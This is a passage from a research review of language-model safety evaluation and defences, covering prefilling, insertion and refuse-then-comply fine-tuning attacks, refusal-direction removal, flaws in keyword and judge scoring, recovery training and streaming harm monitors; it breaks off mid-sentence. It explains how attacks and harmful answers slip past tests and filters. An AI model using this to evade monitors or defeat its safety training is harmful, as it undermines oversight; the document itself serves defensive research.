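The earlier prefilling experiments also count against a strong version of the memorisation claim. Starting the reply with "I cannot" made even base models much safer, though they had no safety training in which to memorise a refusal. Memorisation can't explain why an aligned model refuses when it does, either. Before the attack, most of the 16 models refused over 90% of the HEx-PHI requests, which cover 11 kinds of harm, so they must have been responding to something in the requests.

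The memorisation account explains what happens after the prefix more plausibly than it explains the decision to refuse. Tian and colleagues found a similar division in three models they had fine-tuned on harmful data. The models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test, but new probes fitted to their late layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.97. To make refusals last, Tian and colleagues trained models on complete refusals while keeping the first token close to the original model's. The combination beat either measure alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, so protecting the start of a refusal and teaching the model to finish it seem to be separate tasks.

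## Where in an answer should a safety test look?

If someone may have tampered with a model, a safety test has to cover the whole answer. For other models, the opening is often enough to recognise a safe refusal, because these models seldom refuse and then give a harmful answer. But an answer that doesn't open with a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, so a test still needs a judge to assess those answers, and judges can make mistakes.

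### Four ways to score an answer

A keyword search takes the least computation. It counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Some researchers search only the opening. To count refusals, *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched the first 400 characters of each answer, and *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) searched the first 200. Others stop the model after a fixed number of tokens and have a judge label the partial answer. Letting the model finish and having the judge label the full answer takes the most computation.

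The table shows how each rule labels four kinds of answer, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Refusal phrase anywhere | Refusal phrase in the opening | Judge, answer cut short | Judge, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal, then harm | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong) | Harmful only if the harm begins before the cut | Harmful |
| Harm, then a closing refusal | Safe (wrong) | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
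| Harmless digression | Harmful (wrong) | Harmful (wrong) | Safe | Safe |

Zhang and colleagues searched only the opening because a refusal that comes after a compliant answer doesn't count as a refusal. This correctly labels a harmful answer that ends with a refusal, but still mislabels one that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content. Both keyword rules also count a harmless digression as harmful, since they treat every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

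Even with a perfect judge, the label an answer gets depends on how the scoring guide defines harm. If a model starts a harmful answer and breaks off after half a sentence, the text may be of no use to anyone, so the label depends on whether harm is defined by the model's willingness to answer or by the usefulness of the content.

### What a test of openings would report

The refuse-then-comply attack shows how much a test of openings can miss. After Kazdan and colleagues used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 85.67% of the model's answers opened with a refusal and 56% were harmful. A test that counts every other opening as harmful would report

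100% − 85.67% = 14.33%

If a judge then checked the answers without an opening refusal, the figure could not rise above 14.33%, so at least 41.67 percentage points of harm would be missing from the result. Searching the whole answer for the same phrases could not raise the figure either, because it can only find additional refusals.

The same test would have worked well before the attack. The original model opened with a refusal 90.67% of the time, so the test would have reported 9.33%, close to the measured rate of 8.7%. A provider that compared openings before and after fine-tuning would therefore find a rise of 5 points, when the real rise was about 47. On 300 requests, a 5-point rise is an increase from 28 answers to 43, which chance might explain.

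### When the opening is enough

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that an answer that opens with a refusal is usually safe. They disguised 100 harmful requests as programming tasks and sent each one 100 times to four models, with a defence that told the models to check the request before answering. Nobody had trained these models to refuse and then comply. The judge labelled between 0% and 0.57% of the answers that opened with a refusal as harmful, depending on the model.

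In the table, the opening-only rate is the share of answers that did not open with a refusal. The last column gives the share of each model's harmful answers that opened with a refusal.

| Model | Opens with a refusal | Harmful, opening-only rule | Harmful, judge | Harmful answers that open with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 68.2% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.7% | 31.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
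| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening-only rule would report more than fourteen times as much harm as the judge found. The model often analysed the request, as the defence had instructed, without refusing or complying. A better test would accept answers that open with a refusal as safe and have a judge label the rest.

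This two-step test would miss very few answers, but those could be a large share of the harmful ones. For Qwen, it would miss 0.57% of the refusals, which is about 0.55% of all answers. Only 1.8% of Qwen's answers were harmful, so the test would miss nearly a third of the harmful answers.

The figure of 0.57% also depends on the judge, GPT-5 mini, recognising harm that follows a refusal. Its labels agreed moderately well with one human's on 100 answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Those answers came from an earlier project with different models.

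Keyword rules can also be good enough for comparing ordinary models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared a keyword rule with a judge, GPT-4o mini, across 79 models. The attack success rates (ASRs) from the two methods had a correlation of 0.86, so the methods ranked the models in a similar order. The rates themselves may still differ, and the judge labelled answers to only 493 of the 2,622 requests.

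### Why the low error rate doesn't apply to tampered models

The refuse-then-comply attack raises P(harm | refusal), the error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured. In the attacked Llama model, it was at least 49%. A test that skipped this model's refusals would miss at least 42 percentage points of harm, compared with about half a point if the rate had stayed at 0.57%.

Testers therefore have to measure the error rate on the model under test. A small sample is enough to detect a high rate. If 49% of the answers that open with a refusal are harmful, the chance that ten of them, picked at random, are all harmless is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is low takes many more answers. If a judge finds no harm in n such answers, also picked at random, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so the judge would have to read more than 500 full answers to get that limit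 below 0.57%.

Such a sample covers only the kind of request in the test, so it could still miss a backdoor.

### Cutting the answer short

A judge that labels the beginning of an answer can avoid the errors of a keyword search, but only for the text it receives. Let T be the position of the token where harm begins, and treat T as infinite if the answer is harmless. With a perfect judge, a test that stops after L tokens reports

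ASR(L) = P(T ≤ L)

This rate can only rise as L grows, and it reaches the true rate when L covers the longest answer. Real judges usually need some text after position T to recognise the harm, so they need a longer excerpt than the formula implies.

Cao and colleagues studied 138 fine-tuned models and helped show that benign fine-tuning leaves harmful requests recognisable. They stopped every answer after 128 tokens, and a judge labelled each one as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. For the adapter-tuned models, a second judge agreed with the first in 98.7% of cases on whether the answer complied. Both judges saw only the shortened answers, so their strong agreement can't show what the models would have written next.

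Cutting answers off at 128 tokens probably matters little for benign fine-tuning, because the main damage is that the model stops refusing at the start. It would be riskier when testing a model that refuses first and then complies. In English, 128 tokens is very roughly 500 characters. Under the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, Qwen and Gemma mostly refused, and their typical answer was about 440 characters long. If harmful text followed a refusal of that length, the test would include perhaps one sentence of it. Stock refusals are often much shorter, so the test would include more of the harmful text after them.

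The limit can also vary within a single paper. Wolf and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for their main attack, which changes how a request is split into tokens, but only 128 for two other attacks. They warn against comparing success rates across the attacks because the search effort differed, and the different limits are another reason not to. It is still unknown how much cutting answers short lowers the measured ASR.

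### How the scoring method changes the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with three methods: a keyword search, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a judge model (Qwen3-30B) that followed the StrongREJECT benchmark's scoring guide.

One jailbreak translated requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword search (144 of 150), 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the judge (4 of 150). It ranked first among the eight jailbreaks by the first two methods and last by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues checked the final answers from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help, like the harmless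 digression in the table of scoring rules.

No single correction factor would make the methods agree. The classifier found a higher success rate than the judge for the translation attack, but for a jailbreak based on nested fiction it found no successes, while the judge found a success rate of 37.3%. Without human labels for each answer, the study can't establish which method was right in every case.

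The keyword search can also err in either direction, depending on the attack. It greatly overstated the success of the translation attack, but it would understate the success of a refuse-then-comply attack.

Giving the judge the full answer doesn't guarantee a correct score. StrongREJECT combines three ratings:

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the judge considers the answer a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Suppose an answer opens with a refusal and then gives instructions that rate 5 on both scales. It scores 1 if the judge sets r to 0, but 0 if the opening leads the judge to set r to 1. A full-answer test can therefore miss the answers it is meant to find if its scoring guide treats refusal and harm as mutually exclusive.

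The number of attempts matters as well. If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the original requests, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% by keyword search, the classifier and the judge. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repeated attempts can expose real failures, but they also give a scoring method more chances to raise a false alarm.

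These were jailbreaks on small models, two of them old, and the team didn't repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation. The exact rates may not carry over to other models, but researchers also use the same scoring methods for fine-tuning attacks.

### Errors that judges make

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

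That doesn't mean judges mislabel half of all answers, because the researchers sent human labellers only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals and other easy cases. It also left out harmful answers that the first judge had passed as safe, so the study couldn't count them, and missed harm is the greater danger with refuse-then-comply answers.

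*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some reason to expect such misses. It cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. That fits what Kazdan and colleagues suspected of Llama Guard, but it doesn't show how often today's judges get answers of this kind wrong.

False alarms are better documented. Wolf and colleagues checked by hand 56 answers that Llama Guard 3 had labelled unsafe, and only 39 were harmful. Of the other 17, nine didn't address the request, seven were refusals and one was degenerate text, such as a single repeated word. Degenerate text is a particular problem after fine-tuning, which can damage a model's ability to write. In a larger set of answers, Llama Guard labelled 73% of the degenerate ones unsafe and 16% of the rest. For one fine-tuned Gemma model, excluding degenerate answers lowered an attack's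 measured success rate from 64.0% to 24.5%.

Searching the opening for refusal phrases produced errors too. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight characters in each request, their search missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model. An opening-only test would have counted all of those refusals as harmful answers.

Judges may also disagree because they test for different things. A guard classifier typically checks whether an exchange contains harmful content or intent, while a completion judge checks whether the answer does what the request asked. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a guard classifier and a completion judge gave the same verdict on 87.6% of 310,000 answers. The guard classifier often flagged answers that merely repeated the harmful request.

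In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their judge on harmless requests. It labelled 61% to 70% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, even though there had been no attack, so the team did not report attack success rates.

Harmless requests also show whether a model refuses for the right reason. In an encoded-prompt test that replaced letters with similar-looking characters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 92% in plain text, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests, up from 10%. With only harmful requests, the test would have made the model look safer.

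If researchers have human labels for a sample of answers, they can correct a reported ASR for the judge's mistakes:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the flagged rate by precision only, which removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful answers the judge missed. If a judge flags 30% of answers with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%, this correction gives 27%, while the true rate is 54%. For a model that may refuse first and then comply, the sample checked by humans has to include answers that the judge labelled safe.

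### What a full-answer test costs and should record

Testing full answers takes more compute because the model has to generate more tokens and the judge has to process them. For the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, answers of 1,000 tokens would total 330,000 tokens, compared with about 42,000 if the test stopped each answer after 128. Even the larger total is small compared with a large fine-tuning job. The biggest training set that Kazdan and colleagues allowed their attacker had 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, or 5 million tokens.

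The actual cost is often lower, because a model that simply refuses stops on its own after a short answer. Most of the extra cost of raising the limit comes from models that keep writing. Repeating each request many times multiplies the cost, as does having people check the judge's labels.

The studies score different amounts of text and count different things as harmful, so an ASR needs a description of the method beside it.

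| Study | Text scored | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Up to 128 tokens | A judge labels the answer as compliance |
| Wolf and colleagues | Up to 256 or 128 tokens | Llama Guard 3 labels the answer unsafe |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Depth, Not Breadth* | Up to 16,384 tokens (3,072 for Gemma) | A judge finds that the answer completes the harmful task |
| Helm and colleagues, keyword rule | Whole answer | At least 10 characters and none of 30 refusal phrases |
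| Nguyen and colleagues, judge | Whole answer | A score above 0.5 on the StrongREJECT scale |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers report the definition of success, the score threshold, the number of attempts, the version of the judge, and whether the ASR counts individual answers or requests with at least one harmful answer. Researchers should also report the token limit and how many answers reached it, because those answers might have become harmful if they had continued. They should count failed calls to the judge separately. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard software scored these as safe, so a technical fault could make a model look safer.

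A safety test should record separately whether each answer opens with a refusal, whether it contains harm, and at which token the harm begins. The first two records give P(harm | refusal) directly, so testers don't need to force an opening on the model. The third lets readers use the formula for ASR(L) to calculate the result of a shorter test. It also helps in choosing a defence, because two models with the same ASR may need different defences if harm begins at the first token in one and after a long refusal in the other.

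## Can a model be trained to stop partway through a harmful answer?

A model can be trained to break off a harmful answer and refuse, even when someone else wrote the first words (prefilling). The usual method is to train it on recovery examples, which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Models trained this way resist prefilling much better than ordinary aligned models do. The protection weakens when the harmful text is longer than in training or appears in a different place, and it doesn't withstand fine-tuning on harmful data.

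### How recovery examples work

Ordinary safety training makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues also paired each request with a harmful answer, and made the model more likely to refuse after the opening tokens of that answer. The resulting text, called a recovery example, starts a harmful answer, breaks off mid-sentence and then refuses. Ordinary training data contain no such text, so developers have to construct it.

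The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

α E[−log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the training examples and the random values of k. The first term is small when the model refuses after a harmful beginning. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it, which discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. The weight α was 0.2. The safety data covered only 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal from the original model and a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of it.

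The loss in the first term covers only the refusal. The harmful tokens are context, so training doesn't teach the model to write them.

The length of the harmful beginning, k, is random. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise every length from 1 to 100 tokens is equally likely. If k were always 10, a model could learn to refuse only at the eleventh token. Varying k prevents this, and the examples with k = 0 train the model to keep refusing immediately.

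After this training, the model's predictions for the later tokens of harmful answers differed much more from the base model's than before. The team then attacked the model to test whether it had also become safer.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
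| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Character string added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Character string added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Most harmful of many sampled answers, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Most harmful of many sampled answers, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling results are the most impressive, but prefilling is also the attack most similar to the training. About 30% of the training examples had a longer harmful beginning than any in the test. The results show that the model can stop partway through harmful answers to new requests, but they don't show that it can do so however long the harmful beginning is.

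The other two attacks provide more independent evidence because they let the model write its own opening. Both became less successful, though the attack that adds a string of characters still worked on nearly one request in five.

The model's win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

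Qi, Panda and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data, so they trained a finished model on recovery examples. They consider this worse than including the examples in safety training from the start, which they could not try.

### Recovery training and later fine-tuning

The recovery-trained Llama-2 was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning when Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on it. The last column shows the results of combining recovery training with their constraint on the first five tokens and a gentle start.

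| Later training data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Recovery-trained model, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 5.2% |
| Obedient character | 79.5% | 53.9% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

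All three attacks still got harmful answers to more than half of the requests. The constraint accounted for most of the reduction in the last column. On the original model it had already held the three attacks to 4.6%, 8.1% and 10.9%, so recovery training helped only against the obedient character.

Fine-tuning on complete harmful answers is the direct opposite of recovery training, and its effect may even be strongest where recovery training has acted. A recovery-trained model gives the later tokens of a harmful answer a low probability, so training on that answer usually produces large gradients at those tokens too.

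Recovery training did much more to limit the accidental damage from ordinary data. But these tests used plain requests, which a model can refuse in its first words, so they don't show whether it could still stop partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this on a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B by starting each answer with 100 harmful tokens. The model refused about 90% of the time before further training, but only about 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

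The two results come from different models and datasets, and Alpaca is one of the general instruction sets that weaken refusals most. Still, the results are consistent if ordinary fine-tuning can remove a model's ability to stop partway through a harmful answer while leaving its initial refusals in place. A provider that tested the fine-tuned model only with plain requests would not notice the loss.

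### Five hundred harmful tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) also tested much longer harmful beginnings. Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it answered every harmful request in four benchmarks, with more than 3,500 tokens per answer on average. They then gave other models the beginning of one of these answers and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

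The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused when 500 harmful tokens were already in place.

| Benchmark | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The paper concludes that recovery training only moves the point of failure later in the answer, which leads to an arms race between the length of the attack and the length covered in training. The decline in the refusal rate from about 90% at 100 tokens supports this. But if the Gemma model had the same training as Llama-2, its training included no harmful beginning longer than 100 tokens, and it still refused about half the time at 500. In that case, it must have learned something more general than a list of positions at which to refuse.

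The exact rates are uncertain, because a keyword search over 50 tokens misses any refusal that comes later.

Anthropic still allowed prefilling in 2025, when the same researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 through its API. When its answers were prefilled with 100 harmful tokens, the model refused fewer than 25% of the AdvBench requests. With longer prefills, it refused between 0% and 15%. A provider can prevent such attacks by rejecting prefilled answers.

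### Harm that begins after a refusal

Lyu and colleagues argued in June 2026 that safety training needs to target more than depth. If models continue harmful answers because of autoregressive consistency, the tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text, then harmful text can redirect a model at any point, even after a long refusal. Teaching a model to resist longer harmful openings doesn't prepare it for this.

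The insertion test cuts off an ordinary refusal to a harmful request at a random position, adds the first tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The cut can come late because refusals can be long (one of Llama-2-7B-Chat's ran to 325 tokens). An attack counts as successful if no refusal phrase appears in the next 50 tokens.

The insertion attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and a harmful span of ten tokens could be enough. The team then gave Llama-2 three kinds of further safety training and tested each version with harmful spans of different lengths.

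| Safety training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 50 | Insertion, 100 | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 50 | Prefilling, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 22.3% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after the worst insertion | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings resulted in an attack success rate (ASR) of 18% to 34% in the insertion test, compared with 3% to 6% for training on insertions. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, where training on insertions resulted in an ASR of 0.3% to 10.4%. A model trained to stop only at the start of an answer is therefore less likely to stop later.

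Most of the benefit of training on harmful openings transferred to insertions. Compared with training on plain refusals, it reduced the attack success rate in the insertion test by 76% for 25-token spans and by 60% for 100-token spans. Lyu and colleagues say the benefit transferred poorly, which is too harsh given these results.

Their version of recovery training was also simpler than the original. Every harmful opening was 50 tokens long, whereas Qi, Panda and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 100 tokens and used plain refusals half the time. The more varied training might do better in the insertion test, but it still wouldn't show the model harmful text after a refusal.

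The table also shows that insertion training protects less well against longer harmful openings. It too used 50-token spans, and the ASR for prefilling nearly doubled, from 11.0% to 21.2%, when the harmful opening grew from 50 to 100 tokens. A model therefore needs training on harmful text of different lengths as well as at different positions.

Insertion worked no better than prefilling on the model trained with plain refusals. Anyone who can insert text into the middle of an answer can also put it at the start, so the attack offers little advantage against an ordinary model. The test is more relevant to refuse-then-comply attacks, which make the model itself write harmful text after a refusal. Insertion training gives a model practice with that situation, but Lyu and colleagues didn't fine-tune the trained model afterwards, so it is unknown whether the training's effect would survive an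 attack that teaches the model to continue past a refusal.

### Training against the worst insertion

Lyu and colleagues call their approach adversarial safety alignment. It alternates between two tasks. The first finds the partial answer from which the current model is most inclined to continue the harm, and the second trains the model to refuse from that point:

min over θ of E[−log p(r | τ*; θ)], where τ* is the τ in A with the largest Φ(τ)

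Here τ is a request together with a partial answer, A is the set of partial answers to choose from, r is the refusal and θ stands for the model's weights. The score Φ compares two possible continuations:

Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

H is the average log probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for whichever of four stock refusal openings the model assigns the highest probability. A high Φ means that the model is likely to continue the harmful answer and unlikely to refuse.

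Suppose that after 20 tokens of refusal and a harmful span, H is −0.7 and R is −2.0, so Φ is 1.3. If the same span comes after 150 tokens of refusal, H might be −0.9 and R −3.5, so Φ is 2.6. The method trains on the second case, where the harmful continuation is slightly less probable but a return to refusing is much less probable.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the input with the highest loss, then trains the model to reduce that same loss. Here the search uses Φ, while training uses only the probability of the full refusal. As in the original recovery training, a second loss term for harmless instructions protects the model's ordinary behaviour.

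Nobody can search every possible partial answer, so A contains 32 random cuts of the same refusal, each followed by the same 50 harmful tokens, and "worst" means the worst of these 32. Scoring one harmful continuation and four refusal openings for each cut takes up to 160 calculations per training example. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare this with training on a single random insertion, so it's unclear how much the search adds. Placing harmful text after refusals without searching might give most of the benefit with far less computation.

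The trained Llama-2 also withstood four ordinary jailbreaks better than the original. ASR fell most for the added character string, from 34.5% to 2.5%. The paper reports no scores for usefulness or needless refusals, so a reader can't rule out that the model simply refuses more requests of every kind.

### Training on internal states

Recovery examples change the text a model has to recover from. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also disrupted the model's internal states during training. They started from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden state for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the hidden states makes many models stop refusing. For a hidden state v and a refusal direction u of length 1, the removal is

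v′ = v − (u · v) u

Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random during training and still requires the model to refuse. It selects each layer, and then each token within a selected layer, with probability 0.5, so it affects about a quarter of the hidden states. The model must therefore learn to refuse without depending on one direction in a few layers. The training data also include recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

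The table shows ASR for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after different kinds of training.

| Training | Prefilling | Request disguised as code | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| Plain refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Refusals and recovery examples | 3.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% |
| Refusals and random removal | 83.7% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| All three (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

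Randomly removing the refusal direction during training did nothing against prefilling without recovery examples, and recovery examples did little against attacks that remove the refusal direction. Refusing when the internal refusal signal is weak and refusing after harmful text has begun appear to be separate skills, and a model needs training in both.

DeepRefusal was less reliable on some other models. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and removing the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B worked for 36.9% of requests.

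Resistance to this removal matters for open-weight models, because an attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights. But Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks, and an attacker who can edit the weights can usually fine-tune them too.

How much usefulness the model lost depended on the test. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, general knowledge hardly changed and maths accuracy fell from 75.4% to 72.4%. The score on MT-bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Plain refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27, so about two thirds of the drop came from additional refusal training of any kind.

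### Answering a safer question

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to move gradually from a harmful answer to a harmless one instead of breaking off with a refusal. They call the method DeepAlign and the gradual shift progressive detoxification. To make the training data, they have a model rewrite each harmful request as a similar but harmless one and answer the new version. A safety classifier checks the result, and the harmless answer becomes the training target for the original request.

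Training acts on the last layer's hidden states. One part of the loss moves the states for harmful text towards those for the safe answer, and another keeps the states for ordinary conversations where they were. Because these states carry information about several future tokens, the model may be able to switch to a safe answer before it writes anything explicitly harmful.

Zhang and colleagues had two reasons for not using refusals as the target. If every safe answer is a refusal, an attacker can disable them all by removing one internal direction. Relevant answers are more varied, so they should be harder to suppress together. An informative answer may also serve a user with a legitimate purpose better than a refusal would.

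The paper reports that six existing attacks on two models had low or near-zero success rates, in some cases a hundred times lower than with the best earlier defence. It also reports that the models stayed useful and made fewer needless refusals. The paper addresses jailbreaks, so these results don't cover attackers who retrain the model.

Unlike the other methods, DeepAlign has to be tested with a judge, because its safe answers contain no refusal phrase for a keyword search to find. The judge has to notice if the model answers a safer question but leaves in some harmful detail from the original.

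### Completing undertrained positions

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to incomplete learning at later positions in a response, and they try to complete that learning directly. Their earlier experiment amplified the effect of safety training while the model was answering, which required running the base model alongside it. Their method, targeted completion, builds the same amplification into the weights, so only one model has to run.

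A student model learns to copy the predictions of an artificial teacher, whose logits combine those of the aligned and base models:

z_teacher = 1.2 z_aligned − 0.2 z_base = z_aligned + 0.2 (z_aligned − z_base)

The teacher moves each token's logit a little further in the direction that safety training moved it. For example, if safety training lowered a logit from 4 to 2, the teacher lowers it to 1.6, and if safety training raised a logit from 1 to 5, the teacher raises it to 5.8.

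A second loss term penalises the tokens that the base model favours most strongly relative to the aligned model. It sums the squares of their logits, and the weight on the penalty grows with the share of the vocabulary that the base model favours.

The penalty doesn't always suppress these tokens as Bach and colleagues describe, because penalising the square of a logit pushes the logit towards zero from either side. A token with a logit of −5 would become more probable, other things being equal. Zero is also an arbitrary target, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The teacher may correct for this, but penalising the tokens' probabilities would fit the aim of suppressing them better.

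Bach and colleagues report that targeted completion reduced attack success rates by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models while preserving general ability. The lower end of that range is modest, since a 48% reduction would bring a 90% success rate down to only 47%. These figures don't show whether the improvement would last through later fine-tuning.

The version that worked while the model was answering lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 66.8%. The largest fall was on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, from 53.3% to 48.6%. These results give some idea of the possible side effects, but training the effect into the weights could have different ones.

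### Does the training cause needless refusals?

The evidence on needless refusals is mixed, and recovery examples don't seem to be the main cause. *Any-Depth Alignment* states that recovery training substantially increases needless refusals, often to more than 10% of harmless requests, but its own results for Gemma-2-9B show no substantial increase. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the recovery-trained model refused 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the original. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the refusal rate rose by at most half a percentage point. The paper reports an increase for Llama-2.

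In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct needlessly refused 39.5% of 200 harmless but sensitive requests after plain refusal training and 20.0% when the training included recovery examples. Adding random removal of the refusal direction raised the rate to 28.5% at the strength used in DeepRefusal and 49.5% at the maximum strength. All versions had also trained on 500 examples chosen to reduce needless refusals, so the rates might have been higher without those examples.

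These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmless requests. Recovery training could also make a model stop partway through a legitimate answer that has to contain harmful text, such as a translation of a threatening letter for a court. To measure this, researchers would need harmless tasks in which harmful text appears partway through the correct answer.

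## Can a monitor catch harm that begins late in an answer?

A monitor can catch harm that begins late in an answer, but published detection rates are a poor guide to how often it will. Most harmful answers in the usual tests are harmful from the first sentence, so a monitor can score well by judging the request and largely ignoring the answer. Training a monitor on answers that turn harmful partway through makes it better at catching late harm but somewhat less accurate overall.

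### Filters for finished answers

A provider can check an answer after the model has finished it or while the model is still writing. A filter that checks the finished answer has all the text, so late harm should be no harder to find than early harm. But the provider has to either hold the answer back until the check is done or show it at once and withdraw it if the filter flags it. A streaming monitor scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, using only the text written so far.

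Kazdan and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a filter for finished answers, on the output of their refuse-then-comply models. Attack success rates (ASRs) were 31% to 47% with the filter and 35% to 66% without it. They suspect that the opening refusals caused the filter to misclassify some answers.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also missed most of the harmful answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave after training on openly harmful data, and few of those began with a refusal.

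In October 2026, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues reported similar weaknesses on ordinary models in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 answers from seven open-weight models, none of them trained to misbehave. Llama Guard 3 caught 44.6% of the harmful answers, and only 17.4% of the answers it flagged were harmful. After fine-tuning on the study's examples, it caught 87.6%, and 74.9% of its flags were correct. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the study's definition of harm, which differs from Llama Guard's. Even so, a provider that expects refuse-then-comply answers has good reason to include some in its filter's training data.

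### Teaching a monitor where harm begins

Most safety datasets label whole answers, but a streaming monitor needs to learn which part of an answer is harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The team then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words.

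Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from the token labels and the answer labels together, by minimising

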